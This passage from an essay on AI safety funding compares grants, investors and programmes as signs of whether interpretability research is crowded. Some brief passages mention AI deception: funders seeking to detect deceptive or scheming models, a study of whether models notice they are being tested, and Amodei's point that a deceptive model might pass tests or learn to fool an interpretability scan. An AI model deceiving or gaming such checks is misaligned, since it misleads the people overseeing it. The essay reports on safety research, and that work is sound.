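Grantmakers can also persuade researchers to change direction. Jason Gross, who had worked on mathematical proofs about the behaviour of small models, asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations in which Mendel encouraged more ambitious plans, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million and founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

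One new employee could affect many of these decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The funder also trains potential grantmakers through MATS. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page, fellows in the funder's stream assess projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and pitch neglected work to researchers.

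Open Philanthropy's position on training programmes is more mixed. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* suggests that programmes on subjects such as compute governance and information security may be "relatively neglected" compared with those on technical alignment. But it also lists a two-week bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability among the programmes Open Philanthropy might fund.

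### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a notice for applicants, lists interpretability as one of about eleven research areas. Taken literally, UK AISI's statement implies that it considered interpretability underrated in the same year that Nanda expected the field to be oversubscribed.

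The two views are easier to reconcile for particular research questions. UK AISI's *Interpretability* page lists four goals: better lie detection, methods that will work on future models, useful ways to alter a model's internal states, and ways to find situations in which a model would behave maliciously. For the first three, it separates established problems from those on which UK AISI knows of no earlier work. The new questions include whether researchers could catch lies more reliably by combining probes with interrogation, and whether sparse autoencoders remain useful in fields where AI already exceeds people, such as chess. A newcomer who works on one of these questions joins a large field but may have little direct competition.

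More than 800 applicants sought funding, and 60 projects received it. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them:

- The non-profit LawZero is building an AI system that checks its own hypotheses in ordinary language.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for AI systems.
- Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

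None of the three projects is mainly about interpretability, but UK AISI picked them to show the range, so they are a poor guide to interpretability's share.

Another project shows how hard it would be to calculate that share. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen received enough money for five full-time researchers to spend two years studying whether models can tell that they are being tested. This could count as evaluations research, but Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the project's leaders, has also studied test awareness by altering a model's internal representations.

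When UK AISI announced the grants, it had £27 million for *The Alignment Project*, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and planned another round for the summer. It later said on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Smaller funders

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, has moved most clearly towards interpretability. Its 2026 pilot programme on the subject offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. It wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models away from it. It also wanted these tools to do better than methods without access to the weights, whereas Open Philanthropy had asked only for a comparison with methods that don't use a model's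 internals.

Advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, estimate the marginal value of a grant to each organisation, a method well suited to judging whether a field is crowded. However, the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides its recommendations of about $34 million by whether applications were aimed at fairness, freedom, both or neither, which doesn't show how much went to interpretability. The priorities that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* attributes to Tallinn lean towards restrictions on AI, such as liability laws and off-switches, and don't include interpretability.

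The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. According to the bulletin, the fund gives about $3 million a year and hasn't published a payout report in a long time, so its recent effect on research areas is unknown.

Small grants can still have a large influence on newcomers. Open Philanthropy once gave Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research. ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy* page lists a 2023 grant of $52,000 for Conmy to spend six months working with Nanda. Conmy now runs his own popular MATS stream. Both might have become mentors without these grants, but funding a researcher's early work may also indirectly fund the training of the people that researcher later mentors.

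The AI industry's charitable fund has funded work on subjects other than mechanistic interpretability. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grant paid Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model.

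### From dollars to researchers

Even a complete list of grants would be hard to convert into numbers of people. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes a two-year grant of $737,000 for free course materials, a mentoring programme and research led by Atticus Geiger. The grant funds research jobs now, and the course and mentoring could also affect how many newcomers later choose interpretability.

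Some of the money also buys equipment. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* describes a grant meant mostly for a computing cluster and for hiring graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. If the price of computing doubled, the same research would need a larger grant but would employ no more people.

Regranting also makes funding harder to track. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page says that Open Philanthropy gave the organisation $12 million to pass on to researchers. Part of that money went to a project on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems, which a count of only the first grant would miss.

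Conmy's grant comes to $104,000 a year. At that rate, the $140 million that Coefficient Giving's technical team expected to grant in 2025 would employ about 1,350 people for a year, more than twice the number of technical safety researchers in McAleese's count. Much of the money must therefore have gone to higher salaries, computing, work in later years or other costs. Interpretability's share of grant money could be much higher or lower than its share of researchers.

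### Amodei's call for more

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for expanding the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that many of AI's risks are hard to address because nobody understands how models work. Developers can test for deception by watching what a model does, but a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compared such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

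Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a wide range of problems before a model's release. Developers would use it as an independent check on their training methods, but they should be very hesitant to train models directly on its results, because a model might learn to pass the scan without becoming any safer.

The urgency came from timing. Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point in five to ten years, but thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The essay asked several groups to help:

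- Google DeepMind and OpenAI should put more resources into interpretability.
- Academics and independent researchers should join the field, since much of the work needs little computing. Neuroscientists in particular should consider it.
- Governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but should not yet require the scans themselves.
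- The United States should restrict chip exports to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two to spend on making AI safer.

Amodei also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, and said they should invest more in it if they didn't want this to happen.

This is mainly an argument for moving people into interpretability from the rest of AI and science. Amodei compared the attention interpretability gets with the attention given to new models, not to control or evaluations, so his argument is compatible with Nanda's advice to newcomers who have already chosen safety. But Amodei also told AI researchers in the essay that this was an ideal time to join the field, and some of his readers were presumably choosing between areas of safety.

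The short timeline is a weaker argument for newcomers than for companies, which can reassign experienced engineers within weeks. A student who began training in 2025 might have had little time to contribute before 2027. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was hiring interpretability researchers and investing in interpretability start-ups.

Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The company has since used it in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lindsey's December 2026 update describes a shift towards work that could help with safety soon. This is progress, but the researchers in that audit were specifically looking at whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and a general scan would also have to find problems that nobody suspected.

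### Investors and company jobs

Goodfire raised $50 million from investors in 2025, more than Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on its entire request for technical research proposals. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field had successful start-ups with a good chance of finding a product. Some possible products have little to do with catastrophic risk. Amodei's examples included mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, and models that predict DNA and protein sequences.

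AI companies have also started to give interpretability organisations a role in checking their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo and METR are mainly evaluators, so such agreements could increase demand for evaluations staff as much as for interpretability researchers.

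Companies can increase the number of researchers by training them. Goodfire has offered a part-time fellowship, which *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability* describes as about 20 hours a week on an assigned project, ending in a jointly written blog post. Fellows could try interpretability without giving up all their other work.

But companies also compete for people who would otherwise do safety research elsewhere. Suppose an interpretability start-up hires ten researchers: four from ordinary AI jobs, three from interpretability non-profits and three from control or evaluations teams. Interpretability gains seven people, and AI safety gains four if all ten work on safety. If they all work on products with no safety benefit instead, AI safety loses six. An interpretability headcount that includes every interpretability company would rise by seven in both cases.

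### Whether investment can replace charity

If investors will pay for a piece of research anyway, a charity can do more good by funding something else. The replaceability argument thus applies to money as well as people, and some funders already consider it. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is open to companies, but they have to explain why they need a grant. For its work on externalised reasoning, Open Philanthropy wanted only proposals that went beyond what companies already had a reason to do.

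A charity can also help a project become able to support itself without donations. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* page lists a 2023 grant of $195,000 to start an organisation that would automate interpretability methods and fund its long-term research with commercial income.

Donors can withdraw more money from interpretability if commercial work closely matches what they would have funded. Suppose donors pay for 60 interpretability researchers and investors then pay for 30 more. If the new researchers do exactly what donors wanted, donors can move 30 salaries to other areas without reducing that work. If only a third of the new researchers' work is useful for safety, donors can move 10.

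Investors are unlikely to pay for everything donors want, because public benchmarks, toy models and other basic research are hard to sell. Independent scrutiny also needs donors, because a company's outside assessors may depend on it for access or hope for its business. According to The Information, OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire in the same month that it announced Goodfire as an assessor. This is a good reason for donors to support some assessors with no such ties, though it doesn't mean that Goodfire's assessments are biased.

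Money that donors save on interpretability also won't automatically reach neglected areas. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but few people can find and assess projects for them. If that is right, commercial investment in interpretability mainly frees up grantmakers' time, which helps other areas only if the grantmakers know enough about them to find good projects.
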